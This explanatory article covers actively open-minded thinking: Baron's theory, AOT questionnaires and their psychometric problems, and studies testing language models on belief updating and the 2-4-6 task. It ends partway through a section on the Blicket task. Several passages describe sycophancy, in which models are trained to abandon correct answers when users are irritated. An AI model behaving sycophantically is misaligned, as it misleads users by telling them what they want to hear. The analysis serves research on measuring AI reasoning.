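# Can actively open-minded thinking be measured and trained in AI assistants?

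## What is actively open-minded thinking?

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) means searching for as long as a question deserves, looking for reasons why a favoured answer might be wrong, treating rival answers fairly, and being as confident as the evidence warrants. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the underlying theory in his 1985 book *Rationality and Intelligence* and has revised it since. Psychologists treat AOT as a disposition, a stable tendency across many situations, and have measured it in people since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have run related tests on large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

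Someone asks an assistant whether Rome or New York is further north, and the assistant answers Rome. The user replies that this is wrong because New York has much colder winters. The assistant could repeat its answer, apologise and switch to New York, or keep its answer with a little less confidence and check a map. Rome is further north, by a little over one degree of latitude. The user's reason is weak, because oceans and winds also affect the weather, but colder cities do tend to be nearer the poles, so it deserves some weight, though it is hard to say how much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, describe language models that are too confident in their first answers but doubt them too much when challenged.

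### Search and inference

In his textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, Baron describes all thinking as search and inference. Thinking begins with a doubt, and the thinker then searches for possibilities (candidate answers), evidence (anything that helps to show how good a candidate is) and goals (the criteria that a good answer has to meet). In inference, the thinker uses the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in the light of the goals. These activities have no fixed order. In Baron's example, a student with one free course to fill hears about a class on the Soviet Union. She learns that it requires a twenty-page paper (evidence), realises only then that she wanted something light (a goal), and looks for another history course (a new search for possibilities).

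In this scheme, goals determine how a fact counts for or against an option. Baron gives the example of a heavy car, whose weight counts for it if the buyer wants safety and against it if the buyer wants low fuel consumption. The same holds for an assistant. A user's irritation is almost no evidence about the latitude of Rome, but it is excellent evidence about whether the user likes the answer. If training has pushed a model towards pleasing people, the model will treat irritation as a reason to change its answer. This is one route to sycophancy, the tendency to move further towards what a user says or wants than the user has given reason to.

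The scheme also separates the weight of a piece of evidence from how the thinker uses it. The weight determines how much the thinker should raise or lower their assessment of a possibility, but they may revise it "too much or too little", in Baron's words. The theory treats these two errors alike, although people who talk about open-mindedness mostly worry about revising too little.

### Three standards for good thinking

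AOT is a prescriptive theory of how people should think. Its standards apply to what thinkers can control, not to whether they turn out to be right, which depends partly on luck. *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* (Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues, 2025) lists the standards that Baron derives from the theory. Search should be thorough in proportion to the importance of the issue. Thinkers should be fair to other possibilities, especially those that go against their initial preference. Their confidence should match the amount and quality of their thinking.

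How much search is enough is a matter of costs and benefits. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, says that search should go on for as long as the benefit of more of it exceeds the cost. In simplified form, one more check is worth making when

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the check will replace the present answer with a better one, *G* is how much better off that would leave the person who needs the answer, and *c* is the cost in time, effort or money. Suppose that a further check has a 5% chance of correcting an assistant's answer and costs half a unit of value. If the question is about a drug dose, and a correction is worth 100 units, the check has an expected benefit of 5 units and the assistant should make it. If the question comes from a pub quiz, and a correction is worth 1 unit, the expected benefit is a twentieth of a unit and the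 assistant should just answer.

Too much search is therefore also a failure. "We can think too much," Baron wrote in *Why teach thinking?* (1993), meaning that searching beyond the point where it is useful interferes with the thinker's own goals. Erceg and colleagues add that when a clearly better judge is available, a person who insists on working things out alone may do worse than one who takes advice. An assistant that ran twenty web searches on Rome and New York would break the same rule as one that guessed at the drug dose. Baron thinks people mostly err by searching too little, but the theory doesn't imply that language models must err in the same direction.

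Fairness applies to both search and inference. For search, Baron cites an experiment in which David Perkins and his co-workers asked students to write down their thoughts on disputed questions, such as whether more money for public schools would significantly improve teaching. Most students gave more arguments for their own side. When the experimenters asked them to try harder on both sides, they added very few arguments for their own view and many against it. They already knew the opposing arguments, or could work them out, but had not looked for them. Psychologists call this myside bias, and the theory's name includes "actively" because people need to work against it. In the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Talk About Teaching* column, Baron wrote that "we must work actively against wishful thinking and bias toward pet possibilities".

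The Perkins result also shows why a disposition differs from an ability. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) classify working memory and perceptual speed as cognitive capacities, and the tendency to seek various points of view before reaching a conclusion as a thinking disposition. An assistant that writes good counterarguments on request has shown the ability, but AOT concerns whether it looks for them when nobody asks.

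A long search can still be unfair. Baron distinguishes the amount of thinking from its direction, so a model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers may only be building a case for its first idea. An unfair search also distorts the inferences drawn from it. Baron observes that people choose what to read by its slant, then forget that they did so and change their beliefs as if the evidence had come to them at random. If an assistant searches for "why New York is further north than Rome" and three web pages agree, it should give their agreement less weight, because the wording of the query helped to select them.

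Baron says confidence should depend on how far the favoured possibility is ahead of all its rivals combined, and on how much examination supports that lead. He thinks searching further often takes more effort than it is worth, and then it is rational to hold an unexamined opinion, provided one knows that it is unexamined and is not very confident in it. People can also rely on examination that someone else has done, so AOT is a standard for judging sources too. In *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues*, Baron and High showed 100 adults pairs of statements, such as a scientist saying that an earthquake "won't happen" or that one is "unlikely". The more strongly people endorsed AOT on a short questionnaire, the more they favoured the cautious version over the overconfident one. The correlations were moderate, at 0.36 for trust in the speaker and 0.47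 for the credibility of the statement.

### How far to move

Probability theory gives an exact meaning to the idea of changing one's mind by the right amount. The tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3:1 on an answer mean that it is three times as likely to be right as wrong, or 75% likely to be right. The rule says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

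Suppose that the assistant has no map to consult. Call New York answer A and Rome answer B. The assistant is 75% sure of B, so its prior odds on B are 3:1. Now an adviser who gets such questions right 70% of the time says A. If B is the truth, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is the truth, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio for B is therefore 30/70, or 3/7, and

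3/1 × 3/7 = 9/7

Odds of 9:7 correspond to a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. Confidence in Rome should drop by almost 19 percentage points, but the answer should still be Rome.

The numbers are invented, but the setup resembles experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. As the technology news site DIGIT described them, a model answered a two-option question, such as one about a city's latitude, and then received advice from a second model, along with a reliability score such as 70%.

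If the adviser had said B, the odds on B would have risen to 7:1, or 87.5%. If a second adviser, equally reliable and working independently, also says A, the odds on B fall from 9:7 to 27:49, about 36%, and the assistant should switch to A. If the first adviser merely repeats A, the assistant has learned almost nothing and should leave the odds at 9:7. These figures assume that the starting estimate of 75% was fair and that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. Two models trained on much the same text will probably share some mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

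In this example, a test that recorded only final answers could not distinguish an assistant that adjusted its confidence by the right amount from one that ignored the adviser. Both would answer "Rome" before and after the advice, and would differ only in whether their confidence changed.

The assistant isn't told how reliable a real user is, so it has to estimate the likelihood ratio. A bare "that's wrong" is informative only to the extent that users say it more often about wrong answers than about right ones. If a user disputes everything, the ratio is 1 and the objection is no evidence either way. But the assistant can judge the remark about winters on its merits, whoever made it. The remark would be good evidence if the two cities were in the middle of one continent, but it is much weaker evidence for cities on opposite sides of an ocean.

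### Agreement, neutrality and persuasion

In *Open-Mindedness as a Feature of the Educated Outlook*, the philosopher of education Hare (1979) argued that open-mindedness is a willingness to form and revise beliefs in the light of evidence and argument. He said it has no logical connection with the particular beliefs a person holds, or with being neutral, doubtful or ignorant. On this view, someone can be certain that one city is further north than another and still be open-minded about it, so long as a good map would change their mind. In *Is It Good to Be Open-Minded?* (2003), Hare rejected the charges that an open mind encourages credulity, discourages definite views, and makes people give up on ideas too soon.

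An assistant is therefore not actively open-minded just because it is neutral or undecided. A model that answers every disputed question by saying that opinions differ may have skipped the step of drawing a conclusion from the evidence. When the evidence mostly favors one side, Baron's theory calls for higher confidence, and a balanced answer would be a mistake.

Agreeableness overlaps more with AOT. Baron suspects that American schools have adopted a norm of respect for people with different views, and he counts that norm as part of AOT. But he says it has little to do with appropriate confidence, or with decisions that involve no clash of opinion, such as how to fix a toilet. Likewise, an assistant can be gracious to everyone who disagrees with it and never check its own work. Being suspicious of everything is no better. Baron is wary of the term "critical thinking" because it may lead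 people to doubt when they should trust.

The most important distinction for research on AI is between open-mindedness and readiness to be persuaded, because some of that research uses "open-mindedness" for both. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a benchmark of 107 contentious issues, calls a model open-minded on an issue if it takes different sides when given the same neutral question with two different sets of arguments. A model that always sided with whichever party supplied more documents would meet this definition. Triedman and Shmatikov write that their score fundamentally measures "susceptibility to opinion manipulation", and they don't claim that a higher score is better or worse. AOT requires a model to change its view as much as the strength of the arguments warrants, so a model can fail to meet that requirement by changing sides in response to weak arguments.

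### What an assistant "believes"

Applying any of this to an AI assistant takes some care because of how developers make one. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values to improve its predictions. *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022), a paper on language models and human reasoning, notes that the results often look like thinking, although they come only from training for prediction. Developers then fine-tune the network on sample conversations, people's comparisons of its replies, and rewards for success at tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. This makes replies that resemble the high-scoring ones more likely. None of this training necessarily teaches a model to change its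 confidence by the right amount, and some of it may teach the opposite. For example, if a rater prefers a graceful apology to a correct refusal to change an answer, the model becomes more likely to apologize next time.

Testing an AI assistant for actively open-minded thinking doesn't require settling whether it believes anything in the sense that a person does. According to Baron, the objects of thinking are conscious in people, but the rest of his framework requires only that each possibility has a strength and that evidence can change it. He wrote in the 2018 article that, with a few more assumptions, his account of search could be programmed on a computer, though nobody had done so. Researchers who study models get the strengths from the output, either by asking the model for a percentage or by looking at the probabilities it assigns to possible next words of its answer, such as "Rome"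 and "New York". "Expressed belief" is a fitting name for what they measure because it makes no claim about an inner state.

Expressed beliefs can shift for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that when researchers told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a given race, gender or age, the models' stated confidence shifted to match the stereotype, while their accuracy stayed the same. These models are old now, but the caution applies to any system's verbal reports about itself, including a model's account of how open-minded it is.

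## Can a questionnaire measure it, in people or in AI models?

Most of what psychologists know about who thinks in an actively open-minded way comes from questionnaires. A respondent reads a statement, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", and marks how strongly they agree. Researchers reverse the scoring of statements that an open-minded person ought to reject, then add up the answers. Anyone could give a language model the same questionnaire in a few minutes, but whether its score would mean anything depends on why, and how well, the method works in people.

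### The scales

Inspired by Baron's theory, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first AOT scale in 1997. They started with 56 statements. They wrote some themselves, including "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" (reverse-scored) and "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues", and took others from older questionnaires on dogmatism, openness to experience and black-and-white thinking. In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine statements about how firmly people hold their beliefs, including one that begins "Certain beliefs are just too important to abandon".

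By 2007 the scale had 41 items, and this version became the most widely used. Janssen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric properties of the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale*, found 36 studies from 2007 to 2019 that had used the scale in some form, but 12 of them used a different selection of items, sometimes as few as seven.

Stanovich's group then cut the scale to 30 items for the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), a battery of 20 reasoning subtests published in 2016. Stanovich and Toplak explain that they dropped the items on dogmatism and black-and-white thinking because these traits are related to closed-mindedness but don't define it. They also dropped items that favoured people with progressive politics. For instance, respondents had lost points for turning to religious authorities on moral questions, but there was no equivalent item about relying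 on a university bioethicist.

Shorter scales followed. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) considered how people think they should respond to evidence to be central, so the eight items they used in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* cover only that. Baron's own version has 11 items, listed in full on the reference page *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*. They include "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" and, reverse-scored, "Being undecided or unsure is the result of muddled thinking". Compared with his earlier versions, it has more items on overconfidence and fewer on myside bias.

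Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item scale from 2023. Respondents answer each item on six points from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", with no neutral option. The scale has an estimated reliability of .84. This is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. The estimate comes from older answers to 12 of the 13 items, and Stanovich and Toplak have since reworded several of them.

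### What the scores predict

The scale predicts a surprising amount for a questionnaire about attitudes to thinking. Scores on the 30-item version correlated with performance on all 20 subtests of the CART. On 17 of them, the scores explained differences between people that cognitive ability did not. Many such problems contain a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, people read about Linda, who is deeply concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. "Feminist bank teller" sounds more like her but cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stanovich and Toplak think that people who score high on the scale do well because they are more willing to set aside a first response and imagine alternatives.

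Forecasting offers a more practical check. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 world events in a two-year tournament. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If there are two possible outcomes, someone who gives 75% to the one that occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.5. Open-mindedness was among the key predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge, the time forecasters spent deliberating and how often they updated their forecasts.

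*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) offers a plausible reason for the link. In three studies, people estimated uncertain quantities and had varying control over how much information they collected first. Of the traits tested, only AOT predicted performance. People with higher AOT scores collected more information, and those who collected more made better estimates.

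People with higher scores also tend to hold fewer superstitious beliefs, with correlations between −.38 and −.59 in several of the Stanovich group's samples. The link with conspiracy beliefs is weaker and less consistent, ranging from −.07 in one study to −.48 in another. The scores don't predict who avoids myside bias, the error most closely tied to the definition of AOT.

Correlations like these are the reason to take the questionnaire seriously. Someone can agree that people should look for contrary evidence without looking for it themselves, so it took data to show that the two tend to go together in people.

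### The trouble with the word "belief"

Several research teams found that people with high AOT scores were much less religious, with correlations from −.58 to −.70. This startled Stanovich and Toplak, whose own studies had consistently found correlations between −.25 and −.40. They traced most of the difference to the choice of items. The studies with the extreme results had used short scales in which at least half the items were about revising beliefs, compared with a quarter to a third in the longer scales.

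Those items used the word "belief" without saying which belief. A secular respondent who reads that beliefs should change with the evidence may think of something like a preference for Pepsi over Coke, and agree. A religious respondent may take the same item to be about belief in God, and answer differently for that reason. Stanovich and Toplak admit that this never occurred to them when they wrote the items, "perhaps because of our own secular biases".

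Pennycook and colleagues tested a remedy on a broad American sample. They randomly gave people either the original eight items or a version that replaced "beliefs" with "opinions" and made a few other small changes. The rewording raised the average score from 56.7 to 65.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, about half a standard deviation, and reduced the share of people at or below the midpoint from 43% to 20%. It also weakened the correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20. They point out that people may also be more willing to change opinions, which can be matters of taste, than beliefs about facts. On either explanation, the rewording raised scores without changing how people think.

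### One score or several?

Adding up the answers makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman tested this in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (2018), using answers from 2,735 Finnish volunteers to the 41-item scale. The data fit four related traits rather than a single one: dogmatism, resistance to facts, liberalism, and a tendency to judge people by their opinions. Roughly, two concern knowledge and two concern other people, so someone could be warm towards those who disagree and still ignore what they say.

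Janssen and colleagues were more critical, concluding that it is questionable whether one can learn much about people's AOT from their AOT scores. They used Mokken scale analysis, which tests whether a set of items can rank people on one trait. Its main coefficient, H, is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they all fit one ordering, and by convention a usable scale needs at least .3. In samples of 930 and 509 Dutch students, H for the 41 items was .105 and .100. No subset of the items formed a satisfactory scale either.

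Yet the same answers had an alpha of about .8, which researchers usually regard as good. The two results are compatible because alpha rises with the number of items. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is their average correlation with each other, then, for items with similar variances,

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Stanovich and West reported an alpha of .83 for the 41-item scale in 2007, which implies an average correlation between items of only about .11. The total score on a long list of loosely related questions can be stable without measuring any single trait, as a sum of income, job satisfaction and interest in politics might be.

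Stanovich and Toplak reply that three of the four Finnish factors consist of items they have since removed. The arithmetic partly supports them, since an alpha of .84 from 12 items implies an average correlation of about .30, nearly three times the earlier figure. They also report that these items have a single dominant factor. In addition, the Dutch samples consisted of first-year students at one institution, and a narrow range of people tends to make any such scale look worse. The criticism is therefore strong against the 41-item scale and studies that rely on its total score, but we won't know whether it applies to the newer scale until someone runs the Dutch analysis on the 13 items.

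### Agreeing with a standard and living up to it

Even a perfectly coherent scale would measure only whether people endorse certain standards. Baron's scale comes with a warning: "It is not a measure of thinking itself." He originally wanted to show that how people think is related to how they believe they should think, which requires measuring the two separately.

According to Erceg and colleagues, a person may agree with the questionnaire's standards but not apply them, fail to notice that a situation calls for them, or not know how to apply them there. People can also agree in order to look good. Average scores are often high. On the original eight-item scale, Pennycook and colleagues found an average of about 70 out of 100 in their first sample, with only 19% of people at or below the midpoint. This makes it harder to use the questionnaire to distinguish good thinkers from people who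 know what good thinking sounds like.

Erceg and colleagues built an alternative, a situational judgment test of the kind employers have long used to select staff. Respondents read about a realistic situation and pick the response closest to what they would do. Psychology students in Zagreb wrote 61 scenarios, and the researchers cut and revised these to a final set of 16, which includes three items from a test for managers. Seven concern the direction of search (whether people look for evidence against their view), four concern its quantity, and five concern overconfidence.

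Each scenario has three options, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. In one scenario, a doctor has told a person without symptoms that an unpleasant and risky operation isn't necessary. Looking only for arguments that support this news earns 1 point. Searching further, but without trying to prove oneself wrong, earns 2. Actively looking for evidence that the operation might be needed earns 3. The researchers preferred situations in which the best option has a drawback, such as lost time or other people's disapproval, to make respondents less likely to choose it just to look good.

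Scores on this test correlated with scores on Baron's 11-item scale at .41, .42 and .40 in three Croatian samples of 156, 379 and 128 people. In an American sample of 173, the correlation was only .27, or .35 after a correction for measurement error. Cultural differences might explain the lower correlation, or the Americans, recruited on a paid survey platform, may have read the long scenarios carelessly. The test's reliability was modest, which is typical of tests of this kind. Meta-analyses put their internal consistency between .46 and .68. Responses to each scenario depend on a person's experience of that kind of situation as well as on their general disposition.

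In a separate study of 212 managers and 590 of their subordinates, managers who scored higher on the three items for managers got better ratings from their subordinates for decision-making. The correlation was small, at .22, but the ratings came from people who had watched the managers at work. In the largest Croatian sample, however, adding the longer test to the ordinary scale did not significantly improve predictions of conspiracy thinking, overconfidence or the ability to spot false headlines. The researchers read this as a sign that both instruments measure the same disposition.

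Erceg and colleagues deliberately left trivial decisions out of their test, so it can't detect people who think too much. This gap matters for AI, and Baron's theory also counts thinking too much as a failure. A respondent who always chose the most thorough option would get full marks for search, even if they also spent too long on trivial choices, such as which pen to buy.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used a test that doesn't ask people about themselves. The name comes from a 2011 suggestion that people who understand their opponents should be able to pass for one of them. They recruited 1,200 people from both sides of three British disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Half of them wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Participants from both sides then rated how strongly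 they agreed with each reason. A vegan passes, for example, if non-vegans agree with the vegan's imitation of their reasons at least as much as with reasons that non-vegans wrote.

Mutual understanding was high on all three topics. People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Passing requires people to demonstrate a skill, which is harder to fake than agreement with a statement. But the test measures only one part of AOT, since a good barrister can state the other side's case well without being willing to be persuaded by it.

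### Giving the scale to a language model

No published study appears to have given an AOT scale to a language model and checked the score against the model's behavior. A researcher could simply put each item in a prompt with the six response options, then record the model's answer or the probability it assigns to each option. Interpreting a high score would be harder.

A model can get a high score just by learning what people write about good thinking. The 13 items are on the open web, with the reverse-scored ones marked, and so are Baron's 11. Articles about the scale explain which answers are open-minded, so a model trained on this text could reproduce them from memory. A model that had never seen the scale could also score well, because ordinary writing praises people who consider the evidence far more often than people who ignore it.

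Fine-tuning pushes in the same direction. Brand and colleagues ask who would want to report being closed-minded, and the question applies even more to a commercial assistant. The people who rate a model's replies presumably prefer an assistant that sounds reasonable. Their ratings affect what the model says about evidence, but don't necessarily affect how many sources it opens before answering or how much its confidence changes when a source contradicts it.

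People also learn from their culture which answers sound good, yet their scores still predict something, probably because the same upbringing, schooling and temperament shape what they say about thinking and how they think. A model might have a similar link, since training on text that praises careful thinking could make careful thinking more likely. But showing this would take evidence from models, because the correlations found in people can't establish it. Those correlations don't even transfer fully from one group of people to another. The situational test and the scale correlated less strongly in the United States than in Croatia, and Pennycook and colleagues found that their scale predicted the views of Democrats better than those of Republicans.

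The word "belief" is also likely to cause trouble, because it may be as ambiguous for an assistant as for a religious respondent. Developers train assistants to keep some commitments whatever a user argues, such as refusing to help build a biological weapon. If a model takes "certain beliefs" to mean those commitments, an honest answer would be that some are too important to abandon, and the model would lose points for it. Another model that behaves the same way might take the phrase to mean factual beliefs, such as the latitude of Rome, and get full marks.

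Then there is the simple habit of agreeing. Suppose that a model agrees strongly with every statement, whatever it says, or disagrees strongly with every statement. The number of reverse-scored items alone determines its result, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Scale | Items | Reverse-scored | Agrees with everything | Disagrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanovich and West, 2007 | 41 | 30 | 26.8 | 73.2 |
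| Pennycook and colleagues, "beliefs" | 8 | 5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "opinions" | 8 | 4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Baron, current version | 11 | 5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Stanovich and Toplak, 2023 | 13 | 8 | 38.5 | 61.5 |

A model that rejected every statement on the 41-item scale, including "A person should always consider new possibilities", would look fairly open-minded. A model that agreed with every statement would look closed-minded on that scale and score near the middle on Baron's. A milder tendency to agree would distort scores in the same direction, but less. Researchers can detect the problem by giving each item along with its opposite and checking whether the answers are consistent.

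The prompt around the items matters too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that a model's stated confidence can shift with the role the prompt gives it. An AOT score could also shift if the prompt began by calling the model a careful scientist, and the score would then partly reflect the prompt. Such instructions may or may not also change what the model does.

### What would make a model's score meaningful

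A questionnaire is reliable in people, roughly, when differences in scores reflect lasting differences between people. It is easy to get high reliability figures from a model without measuring any such differences. If a researcher sets a model to always output its most probable answer, the same prompt will give much the same score today and next month. This would look like excellent test–retest reliability, but it shows only that the software is repeatable. Sampling 500 answers from one model is also not equivalent to testing 500 subjects, because the answers vary mostly through random noise in a single system.

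A better approach is to vary what shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the order of the options and the language, and to ask how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between models. With *n* different wordings per model,

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *W*/*n*)

where *M* is the variance between models and *W* is the variance that wording causes within a model. Suppose that models differ from each other by a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, and that rewording moves a single model by a standard deviation of 10. Then *M* is 25, *W* is 100, and a test with one wording has a reliability of 25/125, or .20. It takes 16 wordings to reach .80. These numbers are invented, but a ceiling effect would create just this situation. If nearly all models give nearly perfect answers, *M* is tiny, and small accidents of phrasing decide which model comes first.

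Validity is harder to establish. The score would have to predict behavior on tasks that don't look like a questionnaire, such as whether an assistant with a search tool looks for sources that contradict its first answer. It would also have to do so among models of similar general ability, because greater ability alone may improve both a model's answers to the scale and its searching. Researchers could show that AOT scores in people predict 17 of the 20 CART subtests beyond cognitive ability because they could recruit many subjects. A correlation of .27, like the one between the two AOT measures in the American sample, takes about 105 independent subjects to detect four times out of five. There are many language models, but few are independent, because those from one developer often share data and training methods, and others are modified copies of the same open model.

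Researchers could get around the shortage of models by fine-tuning copies of one model on statements praising open-mindedness until their scores rise. They could then test whether the copies search for evidence and update on it differently from the original. A high score would not be evidence of actively open-minded thinking if the copies behaved the same as the original. If they behaved differently, researchers would have some reason to trust the questionnaire, at least for that model and that kind of training.

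The existing alternatives need similar care. In a situational judgment test, the thorough option is usually easy to recognise, and a model gives up nothing by choosing it, whereas a person at least has to imagine the time it would take. The Ideological Turing Test requires imitating people of every persuasion, which is close to what pretraining teaches, so a model's pass would be evidence of ability but very little evidence of disposition.

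Questionnaires could still be useful. A low score that held up across wordings would be more informative than a high one, because a model that recommends ignoring contrary evidence has a problem even if it never does so itself. People ask assistants how to make decisions, so the standards an assistant endorses matter. Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its behavior could also help distinguish a model that endorses the standards but breaks them from one that never learned them.

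Researchers can measure the disposition itself better in models than in people, though, because they can more easily test a model's behavior directly. Stanovich and Toplak concede that asking people whether contrary evidence deserves attention is no substitute for observing how they respond to it. Testing people this way is slow and expensive, which is much of the appeal of a 13-item scale. With a model, a researcher can run the same problem a thousand times with one detail changed, keep every search query, and record the model's answer probabilities before and after each piece of evidence.

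## Do AI models look for evidence against their own hypotheses?

In a number game that rewards looking for contrary evidence, language models from 2024 and 2025 mostly tried examples that fit their current guess. Some newer models test their guesses much more rigorously in a similar game. AI agents that choose their own experiments do less well, picking decisive ones only slightly more often than chance.

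### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason invented the game. His paper *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) describes how 29 psychology students played it. Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers, gave a reason for each set, and learned after each one whether it fitted. Students were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

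One 19-year-old began with 8, 10, 12, because each number was two more than the last. That set fitted the rule, and so did her next three: 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. She announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time, but the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so no set of that kind could have shown her that she was wrong. A set that broke her rule, such as 2, 4, 7, would have fitted the actual rule and shown her that her guess was too narrow. She announced three more wrong rules, all variations on equal steps, before she tried 1, 4, 9 and got the answer.

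Only 6 of the 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Another 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Wason compared each reason a student gave for a set with that set and all the student's later sets, then divided the number of incompatible cases by the number of compatible ones. This incompatible-to-compatible ratio (I:C) averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried a single set that conflicted with any of their reasons. The 22 also tried fewer than four sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with eight for the six who were right.

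### The same game with language models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the task for AI models. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and then plays 45 rounds. In each round, it states its current guess at the rule and proposes three new numbers. It then gets feedback on whether those numbers fit the rule, but not on whether its guess is correct.

The researchers chose starting numbers that fit several rules at once. For example, 97, 67, 37 are all prime, are all positive, are in non-increasing order, and include at least one prime. Each of these four rules is the hidden rule in a different game, so the starting numbers alone can't reveal which rule is hidden. With four groups of four rules and five sets of starting numbers per group, there are 80 games.

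A second language model judges whether a guess means the same as the hidden rule. The model being tested succeeds if any of its guesses is right, even if it later abandons that guess. To score the tests, a third model translates each guess into a short computer program, which checks whether the next proposed set fits the guess. One of the researchers checked samples of these judgments by hand and agreed with them at least 98.5% of the time.

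For each game, *I* is the number of tests that should fail if the current guess is right, and *C* is the number that should pass. Both counts stop at the first correct guess. The score pools all 80 games:

I:C = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*₈₀) / (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*₈₀)

Pooling tests across games gives unsolved games a lot of weight, because each one contributes all 45 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 22 of the 80 games, but those games supplied about three-fifths of its tests. Wason averaged over people and also compared reasons with later sets, so his 1.79 is not on the same scale as the models' scores.

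Jhaveri and colleagues count 11 models, three of which are the same Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, a model writes its reasoning before it answers. These results are for the plain instructions; the researchers also tried prompts and fine-tuning meant to change the behavior.

| Model | Success, no thinking | Success, thinking | I:C, no thinking | I:C, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
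| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | – | 0.37 | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | – | 0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | 35% | – | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | 50% | – | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 73% | – | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess. Even Gemini tried sets that didn't fit its guess in only about two tests out of five, and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode did so in about one out of eight. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess. In the other 71 games, it never found the right rule in 45 rounds of testing. All these models date from 2024 or 2025 and are older than the assistants most people use now, so the figures may not describe current systems.

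Thinking mode raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their I:C. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reduced confirmation bias doesn't explain the gains. Perhaps the extra reasoning helped the models find a rule that fitted the answers they already had. Without thinking mode, the models wrote about seven or eight tokens (word fragments) per turn, too few to work anything out.

Across models and prompts, a higher I:C was still associated with more success. This could be because some models start with better ideas about which rules are likely. To check, the researchers gave the Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and said that each was equally likely. I:C still correlated with success, though modestly (0.34).

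In this check, the I:C of the thinking models with the plain instructions was now between 0.55 and 1.00, and they succeeded in 69% to 79% of games with only four tests per game. The comparison is rough because these games were shorter and easier, but it suggests that models test more widely when they are shown rival rules. In Baron's terms, part of the trouble may be a poor search for possibilities, because a model that can't think of a rival rule has little reason to test for one.

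### Blickets

Jhaveri and colleagues also used the Blicket task, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. A few objects in a group are "blickets", and a hidden rule determines whether a machine turns on when objects are placed on it. The rule may require at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. The model chooses which objects to put on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to name both the blickets and the rule. There were 192 games of 45 rounds, half with four objects and half with eight. Four objects allow only 16 combinations, so in those games a model could have tried every one.

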